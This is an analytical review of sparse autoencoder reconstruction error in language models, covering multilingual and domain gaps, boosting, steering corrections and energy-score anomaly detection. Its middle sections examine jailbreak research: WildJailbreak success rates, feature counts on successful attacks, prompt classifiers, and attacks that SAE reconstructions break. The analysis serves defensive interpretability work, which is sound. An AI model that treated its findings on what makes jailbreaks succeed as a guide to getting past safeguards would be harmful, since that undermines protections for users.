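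But text split into many small tokens doesn't always get poor results. In *Hard Negatives*, the Qwen tokenizer split Hindi about as finely as Amharic, but AUROC dropped much less for Hindi. In the Serbian study, the difference in token count between the two scripts was almost uncorrelated with the overlap in their active features. That check compared whole sets of features and didn't measure the misses of individual features.

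Subject matter is the easiest cause to remove, because parallel text gives every language the same content. Europarl's score in Gemma Scope lacks this control, since the other subsets of the Pile cover different subjects. The Tiny Aya, Serbian and language-feature studies all used FLORES, a parallel dataset, which solves most of the problem. However, Cohere Labs points out that FLORES sentences contain many names and technical terms in Latin letters, whatever the language around them. These could make a dictionary score better on Gujarati sentences from FLORES than on ordinary Gujarati conversation.

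The models that Harrasse and colleagues released would allow a much cleaner test, because they share a tokenizer but were trained on text that ranges from 20% to 90% English. The published transcoders all learned from balanced text, and their explained variance is reported by layer instead of by language. For each model, a researcher could train an English-only dictionary and a balanced one, with the same number of active features, and measure their error on the same Arabic sentences. If the error depended mainly on which dictionary was used, the dictionary's training text would be the main cause. If it depended mainly on how much Arabic the model had seen, the main cause would be the model, and a better dictionary would do little to reduce the error.

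## Are jailbreak prompts reconstructed worse?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether sparse autoencoders reconstruct jailbreak prompts worse than other prompts. Suresh and colleagues make the most direct claim that jailbreaks are out of distribution, based on their finding that successful jailbreaks activate more features than failed ones. They don't report reconstruction error for any jailbreak, and they don't report their energy score, which combines that error with the active features, for any jailbreak either.

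### What the comparison would need

Higher error on jailbreaks than on ordinary chats would not be enough to show that jailbreaking itself raises error, because the two also differ in length and style. The average user prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M is about 70 tokens long, while most of the jailbreaks that Suresh and colleagues print are over a hundred words long. Error in the residual stream tends to rise with position, so longer prompts could have higher error regardless of what they ask for. Role-play and elaborate instructions, which are common in jailbreaks but also appear in many harmless prompts, could raise error too.

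WildJailbreak, a public dataset for safety training, offers a better control. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, describes four kinds of prompt: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests, harmful requests in the form of a jailbreak, and harmless requests in that same form. Suppose a researcher measured the mean squared error on each kind and got these invented results:

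| | Plain request | Jailbreak form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100 | 130 |
| Harmful | 105 | 136 |

Reconstruction error is 36% higher for jailbreaks than for plain harmless requests, but it is already 30% higher for harmless prompts in the same form, so most of the difference comes from the style. A researcher who compared only jailbreaks with plain harmless requests might conclude that the SAE struggles with attacks. If the bottom right figure were 180, the combination of harmful content and jailbreak form would need its own explanation. The prompts should also have similar lengths and the same chat formatting, and the researcher should measure the error at the same positions in each.

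*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) matches prompts even more closely. It compares the features on a harmful request's tokens when the request appears alone and when it appears word for word inside a jailbreak, so any difference must come from the surrounding text. The method also calculates the reconstruction error, but only to add it back to the activation, so that changing a few features doesn't disturb the model in other ways. Recording the size of that error for both versions of each request would come close to showing whether jailbreak prompts are reconstructed worse. But the jailbreak text can push the request to a later position, so the experiment would also need versions with harmless text of the same length around the request.

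### The WildJailbreak experiment

Suresh and colleagues drew 9,938 jailbreak prompts at random from WildJailbreak and had Llama 3.1 8B generate one reply to each at temperature 0, so that it always picked the most probable next token. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then graded the replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as a success, so 4,571 prompts (46%) succeeded and 5,367 failed.

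The rule is fairly broad because a reply can score 3 for engaging with the request without due caution, even if nothing in it is glaringly inappropriate. The successful group may therefore contain many mild requests that Llama had less reason to refuse.

Suresh and colleagues ran Goodfire's layer 19 dictionary on the activation of each prompt's last token. Successful prompts activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success, and failed prompts activated 5.3. Successful prompts also had a higher L0 across the whole dictionary, although the text doesn't include an average for either group.

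They interpret the extra features as irrelevant concepts that distract the model from refusing. Typos also increased the number of active features in their earlier experiments, so they expect successful jailbreaks to be further out of distribution than failed ones.

### Do more features mean a less familiar prompt?

The experiment includes no harmless prompts, and Suresh and colleagues say they did not aim to compare harmless and adversarial prompts. Their results can therefore show at most that successful jailbreaks are less familiar than failed ones, and even that depends on how many features harmless prompts activate. If harmless prompts activated 12 of the 100 features on average, the successful jailbreaks would be closer to normal than the failed ones.

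This could well happen, because the last prompt token may already carry information about the coming reply. Refusals are alike, and many begin with something like "I can't", while a story needs a setting, characters and a tone. The four successful jailbreaks in the paper's appendix all ask for a role-play, a sketch or a piece with invented characters. If the activation before such a reply takes more features to describe than the activation before a stock refusal, L0 will be higher for successful jailbreaks even if they are familiar. In that case, a harmless request for a story should have about as many active features as a successful jailbreak, which would be easy to check.

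The figures of 10.2 and 5.3 are weaker evidence than they look, because Suresh and colleagues chose the 100 features for their correlation with success. Some gap would appear even if no feature had anything to do with success. Across 9,938 prompts, an irrelevant feature typically has a chance correlation of about 0.01 with success, and the top 100 of 65,536 such features would average about 0.032. The average chosen feature is active on about 7.5% of prompts, so a correlation of 0.032 would make it about 1.7 percentage points more common among successful prompts. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of about 1.7 active features across all 100. The reported gap is 4.9, so most of it is probably real.

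But a real gap in these features doesn't show that successful jailbreaks activate more features overall. The 100 features most correlated with failure would presumably show the opposite gap. Failed prompts also activate about half as many of the chosen features as successful ones do, so these features aren't exclusive to successful jailbreaks, despite the paper's label for them. The higher total L0 is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on choosing features by their correlation with success. But L0 only counts active features, and an SAE can use more features while reconstructing an activation just as well.

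Suresh and colleagues also tested how well feature counts separate the two groups. They used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of one group and labels everything outside it as anomalous. It correctly identified 68.0% of failed jailbreaks and 67.4% of successful ones, or 67.8% overall. Labelling every prompt in the full set a failed jailbreak would be right 54% of the time.

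The classifier used only the count of "additional" active features. If these are the 100 features chosen for their correlation with success, the method relied on data about which jailbreaks worked, unlike an ordinary anomaly detector. The accuracy would also be somewhat too high if the test prompts were also used to choose the features.

For comparison, Suresh and colleagues ran Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that screens prompts before they reach a model. It flagged 48.3% of the jailbreaks. This is hard to compare with 67.8% because the two classifiers do different jobs. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the tool labels a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether the prompt is harmful or likely to succeed. A harmful request presented as fiction may not do this. The feature classifier only had to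 distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones, and its accuracy doesn't measure how many harmless prompts it would flag.

### Jailbreaks in the dictionary's own training data

Goodfire's dictionary was almost certainly trained on jailbreaks. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* explains that its creators deliberately kept unsafe conversations so that researchers could study them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the dataset, and the creators expect it missed many more.

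The paper also counts jailbreak attempts for seven of the 25 models in the dataset. The total is 27,503 conversations, including 15,925 with Vicuna-13B, the most used model. Attempts make up nearly a quarter of Vicuna-33B's conversations. These counts cover every conversation in which the tool flagged a user's message, so they include plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks, and some prompts are duplicates.

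*WildTeaming at Scale* gives a stricter count. It started from flagged single-turn conversations and kept the prompts that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. This left 7,873 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, equal to about 0.8% of its conversations. The dictionary's training data therefore included some text of this kind, though only a small share.

The WildJailbreak prompts in Suresh and colleagues' experiment combine tactics that researchers found in real conversations, and about 41% of the examples of those tactics came from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Language models wrote the final prompts, so the wording is new, but many of the tactics were in the dictionary's training text. If the activations on these prompts are unusual, it is probably not because that text lacked jailbreaks.

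Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama is familiar with the basic meaning of these prompts but may not have seen enough similar examples in its safety training. What matters for reconstruction, however, is whether a prompt is rare in Llama's pretraining text or in the dictionary's training text. A prompt that is rare in safety training could be common in both, and then there would be little reason to expect high reconstruction error.

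Jailbreak prompts vary widely in how predictable their text is to a language model. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured the perplexity (the exponential of a language model's average loss per token) of successful attacks. Its own attacks, written in ordinary language, had a perplexity of about 8 to 9, or a loss of roughly 2.1 per token. Attacks by another method, which often look like gibberish, had perplexities from about 2,300 to 4,300, or a loss of about 8. An SAE might reconstruct the first kind normally and the second kind badly, so its average reconstruction error on jailbreaks would depend mostly on the proportion of each kind.

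*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) also suggests that many real attempts look ordinary. It found substantial overlap between jailbreak attempts and normal conversations on several measures of text complexity, using 2.2 million conversations. However, it identified attempts by message toxicity, which is a crude criterion, and similar text complexity doesn't guarantee similar activations.

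### The deleted features

Goodfire's public dictionary would be a poor choice for the test even with well-matched prompts, because Goodfire removed the features it considered harmful. McGrath and colleagues explain that these features reflected parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is further evidence that the dictionary learned from unsafe conversations.

Suppose an activation contains a deleted feature at a strength of 3, at right angles to the other active features. Deleting it adds 9 to the squared error and lowers L0 by one, because the encoder doesn't activate another feature in its place.

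The deletions might explain part of the difference in L0 between successful and failed jailbreaks. Llama is probably more likely to refuse a prompt with graphic criminal content than a mildly improper one. If so, failed jailbreaks would have lost more of their features to the deletions, which would lower their L0 relative to successful ones. No direct evidence supports this, but it is easy to test by repeating the experiment with the complete dictionary and checking whether the difference remains. Goodfire invites safety researchers to request the removed features.

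### Replacing the activations on harmful prompts

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) come closest to testing reconstruction. In six models, they replaced the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how often the models produced harmful replies. On plain harmful prompts, the rate fell in five models. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, it fell from 29.6% to 1.8%. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a Goodfire sparse autoencoder at layer 19, it rose from 18.8% to 26.1%.

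The reconstructions evidently leave out or distort something that affects how models respond to harmful requests. But whether harmful replies become more or less common is a poor guide to how much the reconstructions lose. A model may produce fewer harmful replies because it refuses more often, or because the reconstruction has damaged its ability to answer anything.

One possible reason for the rise in Llama 3.1 8B is that Goodfire deleted some features that would have helped the model recognise a harmful request. In Llama 3.3 70B, where Goodfire removed only about 3.5% of the features, the rate of harmful replies fell from 21.6% to 10.1%. That fits the explanation, but two models are weak evidence. The rise may also be partly due to chance, because each rate is based on only about 218 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 points.

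Saiyed and colleagues also varied L0, the average number of active features, in the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. They used attacks that automated search had tuned to the model without an SAE. On that model, 77.3% of the attacks worked, compared with 21.2% when the dictionary averaged 310 active features and 0.9% when it averaged 11. Sparser dictionaries generally reconstruct less accurately, so this suggests that the attacks depend on details lost in reconstruction.

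Harmless prompts might depend on such details just as much. An attack tuned to one exact model could also be so fragile that almost any disturbance would break it. To test whether the SAE's errors affect the model differently from random errors of the same size, researchers could replace each activation with a random point as far from it as the SAE's reconstruction is, as Gurnee did for GPT-2. They would also need to measure the reconstruction error on both attacks and harmless prompts, which this study does not report.

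### What fine-tuning can establish

Suresh and colleagues also used the features to make Llama refuse more jailbreaks. They trained small additions to the attention weights before layer 19 to move the feature strengths on successful jailbreaks toward the average for failed ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the share that Llama complied with fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09 percentage points. Llama also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 3.0% instead of 3.5%, so the training did not make it refuse more in general.

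This is good evidence that the activation at the last prompt token affects whether Llama complies, and that the dictionary captures enough of that activation to be useful for training. It is much weaker evidence about unfamiliarity, because the target was the average state just before a refusal, and moving the model toward that state should produce refusals whether the original prompts were strange or ordinary. The training also used the strengths of all the features, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the 100 supposedly distracting ones.

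Suresh and colleagues applied the same method to speech transcripts, training Llama to bring its features on error-filled transcripts closer to those on the original written passages. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 8.9 points on the transcripts, to 58.3%. But it also rose by 7.9 points on the original passages, to 67.9%, although these were supposed to be familiar already. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from something other than correcting unfamiliar inputs, such as practice with that kind of passage.

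Reversing the jailbreak experiment would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train Llama to move its features on failed jailbreaks toward the average for successful ones. If compliance rose about as much as it fell in the original experiment, the features would seem to control refusal in both directions, and there would be no need to suppose that either group of jailbreaks was unfamiliar.

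## Does adding the missing data restore reconstruction?

Training a sparse autoencoder on the kind of text missing from its training data improves its reconstruction of that text. In some cases, it then reconstructs that text as well as ordinary English. But the broadest experiment with added languages did not measure reconstruction. This approach also requires knowing which text is missing and collecting a lot of it.

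### Two dictionaries that differ only in their training text

The cleanest test is to train two dictionaries on the same model with the same settings but different text, then score each on both texts. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this for the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one dictionary on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with 32,768 features, an L1 penalty and 400 million training tokens. All the text was in Qwen's chat format, so unfamiliar formatting can't explain the results.

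| Test text | Training text | Active features | Explained variance | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Chats | The Pile | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |
| The Pile | Chats | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |

Each dictionary reconstructed its own kind of text with less error than the other dictionary did, even though the other used more features. The gap would probably be wider if both used the same number of features.

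The dictionary trained on chats still left 18.8% of the variance on chats unexplained, compared with 24.6% for the dictionary trained on the Pile. The difference in training text therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the Pile dictionary's error on chats. The share is about the same for the chat dictionary's error on the Pile. The exact share is uncertain because these scores come from only 20 sequences of each kind of text and one dictionary per dataset.

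Average scores can understate what a dictionary misses. Kissane and colleagues also studied the refusal direction, which is the average activation at the end of 64 harmful instructions minus the average at the end of 64 harmless ones. They reconstructed both sets of activations with each dictionary and recomputed the difference. The chat dictionary's result was much closer to the original direction. One feature from the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction better than 32 features from the Pile dictionary.

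Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for a dictionary to learn a feature for them, although text that mentions harm is common there. A dictionary trained on the base version of Qwen with chat data captured the direction better than one trained on the chat version with the Pile. For this concept, the training text mattered more than using the matching model version.

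### Twenty-one languages instead of one

*Multilingual Steering by Design* applies the same idea to languages but reports no reconstruction scores. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it trains one set of dictionaries on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia in 21 languages, with everything else identical. It then tests how well the features can control the language a model writes in.

To steer a model toward Arabic, for example, they averaged the feature strengths on Arabic text, subtracted the average on the other languages, and added a multiple of the result to the model's features. The prompt asked in a third language, such as German, for a translation of an English sentence. A classifier then checked whether the output was in Arabic, and COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared it with a human translation. The scores below are averages over all such pairs among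 20 languages:

| Model and layer | Dictionary | Output in intended language | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4% | 73.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | English only | 52.2% | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | Gemma Scope | 45.0% | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | English only | 60.9% | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Llama Scope | 0.1% | 2.7 |

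The extra languages made little difference. In Gemma they slightly improved both the translations and how often the output was in the intended language. In Llama they improved the translations, but the output was in the intended language less often. At layers 6, 13 and 15, Llama's English-only dictionaries produced the intended language 4 to 15 percentage points more often than the multilingual ones, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that multilingual dictionaries do consistently better on both measures.

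At these layers, both new sets of dictionaries outperform the released ones by far more than they differ from each other. An English-only dictionary scored 11 COMET points above Gemma Scope, and adding 20 languages gained another 0.4, so language coverage can't explain most of the gap with Gemma Scope.

Steering strength might explain the difference between the dictionaries, because the experiment used one fixed strength for each model, and a value that suits one dictionary can be far too strong or too weak for another. The order reverses at layer 6 of Gemma, where steering with Gemma Scope produced the intended language 74% of the time and steering with either new dictionary almost never did.

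The experiment also trained on so little text that adding languages was unlikely to improve reconstruction much. The corpus held 2.1 billion tokens, but training used only about 123 million (30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens), or about 6 million per language if split evenly. Gemma Scope's dictionaries trained on at least 30 times as much text in total.

Even a large improvement in steering would have been only indirect evidence about reconstruction, because steering toward Arabic requires only a direction for the language, not features for the meanings of Arabic words.

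### Medical text

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions with their answers, and compared their reconstruction on medical text with that of Gemma Scope dictionaries. The medical dictionaries explained 15–20% more of the variance at every L0 tested. They also recovered more of the loss.

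The comparison can't separate the effect of medical content from other differences, because it doesn't include a general-text dictionary trained in the same way. About 94% of the examples come from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, so some of the gain may come from learning the format of that exam. Training also used 49 million of the dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, which leaves very little unseen text for testing. The study didn't test the dictionaries on non-medical text, so it's unclear whether specialising made them worse at reconstructing it.

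A linear formula also predicted less of the error from the activation than it did for Gemma Scope. If the linearly predictable part of the "dark matter" is mostly unlearned features, as Engels and colleagues propose, it should shrink when a dictionary learns the features needed for medical text.

O'Neill and colleagues give contradictory accounts of the nonlinear error. They report that it was higher for the medical dictionaries when measured as a share of the activations' variance, which means it grew even though the total error fell. Elsewhere they describe it as smaller. Either way, new training text seems to help mainly with missing features and much less with the mistakes an SAE makes when estimating the features it has.

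### A second dictionary for the errors

Training a new dictionary for every domain is expensive, and the result may be useless elsewhere. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, instead keep the old dictionary and train a small second one on its mistakes. The method has four steps:

1. Run text from the new domain through the language model and collect the activations.
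2. Reconstruct each activation x with the old SAE, whose weights stay fixed, and calculate the error, e = x − x̂.
3. Train the second SAE to predict e from x, with the usual penalty for using many features.
4. Afterwards, run both SAEs on each activation and add their outputs.

In the earlier example, the Finnish contract has the activation (3, 0, 4), and the dictionary has no feature for the third axis. The old SAE returns (3, 0, 0), so the second SAE learns to produce (0, 0, 4), and the two outputs sum to the exact activation. On an English contract, (3, 0, 0), the old SAE makes no error, so the second should output zero. Koriagin and colleagues left out the constant vector that a decoder usually adds, so that the second SAE outputs zero when none of its features are active.

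They tested this on layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B. The old SAE had learned from FineWeb-Edu and used about 50 features per token. Each second SAE had 1,024 features, used about five at a time and trained on a billion tokens from one domain. The last column below shows what happened when they instead retrained the whole old SAE on the new domain:

| Test text | Old SAE | With second SAE | Old SAE retrained |
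|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 |
| General English web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 | 0.448–0.517 |

The second SAE raised explained variance on chemistry and Russian to about the level of general English, and barely changed it on general English itself. Retraining raised it more on the new domain but severely reduced it on the old one. Attaching all three second SAEs at once lowered explained variance on general English only to between 0.712 and 0.715.

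The second SAE also lowered Qwen's loss, by 0.17 on chemistry, 0.19 on the debates and 2.66 on Russian. The drop on Russian means that the probability of the correct token rose about 14-fold, so the old SAE had been making Qwen's predictions there much worse.

Koriagin and colleagues also provide some of the best direct evidence that an English dictionary reconstructs other languages worse. They repeated the test in six more languages:

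| Language | Old SAE | With second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| German | 0.559 | 0.733 |
| Italian | 0.543 | 0.742 |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 0.735 |
| Polish | 0.510 | 0.748 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 |

The old SAE scored lowest on the two languages with non-Latin scripts. Its number of active features hardly changed, ranging from 48 to 58, so someone checking only that number would have missed most of the problem. Adding five features per token removed about half of the remaining error in Russian and Japanese. Much of the missing variance must therefore lie along a small number of directions, perhaps including a component shared by all text in the language.

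However, the size of the gap depends on the SAE. Llama Scope, also trained mostly on English, explained 0.657 of the variance on Russian and 0.672 on general text, so there was little gap to close. Adding a second SAE raised the variance explained on Russian to 0.713 and lowered the loss by only 0.13. Llama Scope's training text may have contained more Russian than FineWeb-Edu, which could explain the smaller gap, but the language models and training methods also differ.

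The second SAE restores reconstruction to the level of general English, but it closes just part of the gap to the retrained SAE, 72% in Russian, 55% in chemistry and 52% in the debates. The retrained SAE is a demanding standard because its whole dictionary could specialize in one domain, but its results show that a much better reconstruction is possible with about the same number of active features.

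Adding features to the old SAE is simpler than training a second one and works nearly as well. Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 new features and trained only those. This explained slightly more variance in Russian (0.741) and chemistry (0.726) than the second SAE did, but it used more active features and did slightly worse on general text. The second SAE's clearest advantage is that it interferes less with the first.

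That advantage requires a lot of training text. Second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and the harm became negligible only after about 200 million tokens. This would be a serious obstacle for languages with little available text and for jailbreaks. The 9,938 jailbreak prompts that Suresh and colleagues used would total about 2 million tokens at 200 tokens each.

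*Domain specific SAEs*, an earlier post about Gemma 2B, used only 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks per subject to compare three options: retraining a general SAE, training a small one from scratch, and training a small one on the general SAE's errors. The SAE trained on errors recovered slightly less loss than the other two, but its features were rarer in ordinary web text and less like those of the general SAE. In a blind test, two people also judged its features more specific to the subject than those of the SAE trained from scratch.

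Retraining improved reconstruction but hardly changed the encoder. The features still activated on the same texts, so a researcher would have given them the same labels. A better reconstruction score after adding data therefore doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has gained features for the new subject.

### Adding the error back

When nobody has the missing text, researchers can at least stop the error from damaging the model. Suppose they want to change a few features, turning the strengths z into z′. If they pass Dz′ to the next layer, the model loses everything that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, even where they changed nothing. Instead, they can add the original error to the edited reconstruction:

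new activation = Dz′ + (x − Dz) = x + D(z′ − z)

The original reconstruction cancels out, leaving only the edit. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) therefore skips the SAE while steering and strengthens a feature by adding that feature's direction to the activation. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) does the same to keep reconstruction error out of the model. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses the longer formula because it prevents feature strengths from falling below zero, so lowering a feature of strength 2 by 5 removes only 2.

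Using the original two-feature dictionary, removing the legal feature from the Finnish contract without this correction gives (0, 0, 0), which removes the Finnish part too. The correction changes the result to (0, 0, 4), which keeps the Finnish part, but no feature represents that part and editing the features can't change it.

On unfamiliar text, a large part of the activation can pass through unchanged in this way. On Japanese, for example, the old SAE that Koriagin and colleagues tested left about 65% of the variance unexplained. If the cause of a harmful answer were in the unexplained part, removing every suspicious feature would not remove that cause.

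The error can also contain part of a known concept. If an activation contains a concept at strength 3 and the SAE estimates 2.5, the other 0.5 is in the error. Setting the feature to zero removes only the 2.5, because the correction adds the 0.5 back.

Adding the error back also makes a dictionary's failures harder to notice. With no edit, the new activation equals x exactly, so even a dictionary of random directions would have a delta loss of zero. *Multilingual Steering by Design* adds the error back, so its scores don't measure how badly any of the dictionaries reconstruct Arabic or Japanese. Llama Scope's collapse in that experiment must therefore have come from an edit with the wrong direction or size, not directly from lost information.

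SAE error is also a problem for researchers who trace how a model reaches an answer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treats the error as a separate component alongside the features and estimates how much each one affects the output. The paper studies how Pythia-70M, a very small model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. The SAE errors accounted for only 1–15% of the variance, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing the errors at attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

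*What is the functional role of SAE errors* found the same difference in Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope. The error seems to contain information about the specific sentence. When the researchers copied the error from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, the model moved toward the other verb form. This is evidence against the explanation that the error carries no particular meaning and helps only because later layers need input that looks like a normal activation. The post also suggests that errors matter more on rare and out-of-distribution prompts, but its experiments used ordinary English sentences.

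## How can reconstruction error be turned into an anomaly detector, and how well does it work?

Researchers turn reconstruction error into an anomaly detector by choosing a threshold and flagging every input whose error exceeds it. In the closest published test on a language model, Suresh and colleagues used an energy score that adds the error to a measure of how unusual the active features are. The score separated clean stories from badly misspelled ones almost perfectly, and from lightly misspelled ones fairly well. It is unclear how much the error contributed.

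### The classical assumption

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, mostly images. Many of these methods rely on the assumption that a model trained to reconstruct only normal data will reconstruct anomalies less well. A factory could train an autoencoder on pictures of intact bottles, then inspect any bottle whose picture it reconstructs poorly. The factory wouldn't need to collect broken bottles or predict how bottles will break before training the model.

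Some methods use a sparse version of this assumption, which is closer to how an SAE works. They assume that a few basic parts can rebuild any normal input, while an anomaly will leave a larger error or need many parts (a dense code).

Suresh and colleagues apply both versions to language models. They expect an unfamiliar input to cause high reconstruction error, many active features, or both, provided the SAE approximates the model's activations well. The check could run while the model processes a prompt, before it generates a response.

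Unfamiliar inputs don't always raise the reconstruction error or the number of active features. Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder reconstructed half-erased digits about as well as whole ones, and an unfamiliar activation can switch features off as well as on.

### The energy score

For an activation x with feature strengths z, the energy score is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the SAE's median reconstruction error on its training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i is active. The first term is the error relative to a typical training error. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, giving more weight to rare ones.

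Suppose a feature is active with a strength of 2. What it adds to the score depends on how often it was active in training:

| Active on this share of training examples | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 × ln(999) = 13.8 |
| 10% | 2 × ln(9) = 4.4 |
| 50% | 2 × ln(1) = 0 |
| 90% | 2 × ln(1/9) = −4.4 |

A feature that is active on most training examples lowers the score. A feature that was never active in training would have an infinite weight, so an implementation needs a minimum value for pᵢ.

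Suresh and colleagues justify the score by the number of bits needed to describe an input, and the logarithm fits that idea. In an efficient code for recording which features are on, an active feature costs −ln pᵢ and an inactive one costs −ln(1 − pᵢ). Switching a feature on therefore raises the cost by the difference, ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ), which is the weight in the formula. (This treats the features as independent, and natural logarithms only change the unit.)

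But the formula also multiplies each weight by the feature's strength, which a code that recorded only whether each feature was on or off would not do. Longer activations can therefore score higher even if they point in familiar directions. If the encoder has no bias, doubling an activation's length quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

They also argue that an input that takes many bits to describe is unlikely under the training distribution. This is risky to assume in general, because Yang and colleagues report that probability models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to normal ones, and that an input's complexity strongly affects its likelihood. For example, a page of repeated dashes would be a strange prompt, but if it activated only a few weak features, its energy score could be lower than that of an ordinary paragraph.

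### Which term dominates?

The two terms appear to be on very different scales in the published scores, although dividing by s is meant to make them similar. Under the printed formula, the error term should be about 1 for a typical token, since s is the median error. The mean score on clean stories is 527.9, so the feature term would have to account for nearly all of it.

The feature terms could easily outweigh the reconstruction error in the energy score. For example, 50 active features with an average strength of 2, each active on 1% of training examples, would add about 460 to the score. If the reconstruction error then doubled on misspelled text, the score would rise by only about 1. The energy score would in practice measure feature activity, so its success would provide almost no evidence about reconstruction error.

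The score may also mix two measures of error. Suresh and colleagues describe the error as a mean squared gap, but their formula uses the squared length, which is a sum over coordinates. The toy model's activations have 512 coordinates, so if the calculation used the mean for s but the sum for the numerator, the error term would be about 512 and would make up nearly the whole score. An increase of 40 points could then be an 8% increase in error.

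That reading fits the results for Llama 3.1 8B less well. Its activations have 4,096 coordinates, so the error term would be about 4,096 on typical training text. The mean score on clean stories is 771.8, so the error on those stories would have to be less than a fifth of the typical training error. A third possibility is that a few tokens with very large errors pull the mean far above the median.

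Feature activity therefore probably dominates the score, but this is an inference from the definitions and the averages. Publishing the two terms separately would show whether it is correct.

### Scores on typos, poetry and Shakespeare

Both misspellings and other writing styles were new to the toy TinyStories model and its dictionaries. The toy model's scores below come from layer 6, and Llama's come from Goodfire's dictionary at layer 19:

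| Model | Text | Mean energy score | Change from clean stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | Clean stories | 527.9 | |
| Toy model | Modern poetry | 558.0 | +5.7% |
| Toy model | Stories with typos in 50% of words | 568.7 | +7.7% |
| Toy model | Shakespeare | 600.4 | +13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean stories | 771.8 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stories with typos in 80% of words | 858.9 | +11.3% |

The order is sensible, with Shakespeare further from children's stories than modern poetry is. The two models' scores are not comparable because each dictionary has its own s, frequencies and feature strengths.

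A difference in means is also hard to interpret without the spread of scores. A gap of 40 points is large if clean stories typically differ from one another by 10 points, but small if they differ by 100. In Llama, the scores of clean and misspelled stories overlap more than in the toy model, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to typos in Llama's pretraining text. The dictionary may also contribute, because it was trained on chats and even clean children's stories may be somewhat out of distribution. Its score on held-out chats would be a fairer baseline.

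To measure how well the score separates clean stories from misspelled ones, they trained a linear classifier on it. They did the same for two established measures that don't need an SAE. With only one number as input, a linear classifier can do little more than choose a cut-off, so the AUROC depends on how the measure itself ranks the stories.

One of the established measures is Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of an activation from the training mean m, adjusted for how much the training activations vary in each direction:

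distance = √((x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m))

C is the covariance matrix of the training activations. Suppose the activations vary along two uncorrelated axes, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. A point 10 units from the mean has a distance of 1 if it lies along the first axis and 10 if it lies along the second. The measure treats the training activations as one oval cloud, so it can miss an unusual activation in an empty region inside the cloud.

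The other measure is entropy. Suresh and colleagues don't give a formula for it, but it normally describes how widely a model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens. The results for the toy model were:

| Measure | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

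The energy score's lead over Mahalanobis distance is useful but modest, given the compute needed to train an SAE. Averaging each score over a whole sample also made the task easier. Scores for short prompts would be noisier because they average over fewer tokens.

The comparison leaves out the most informative alternatives: reconstruction error alone, the number of active features alone, and the model's next-token loss. Without the first two, we can't tell whether the energy score needs both. Next-token loss would probably be a strong competitor, because a model trained only on correctly spelled stories should give a wrong letter a very low probability, and computing the loss doesn't require a dictionary.

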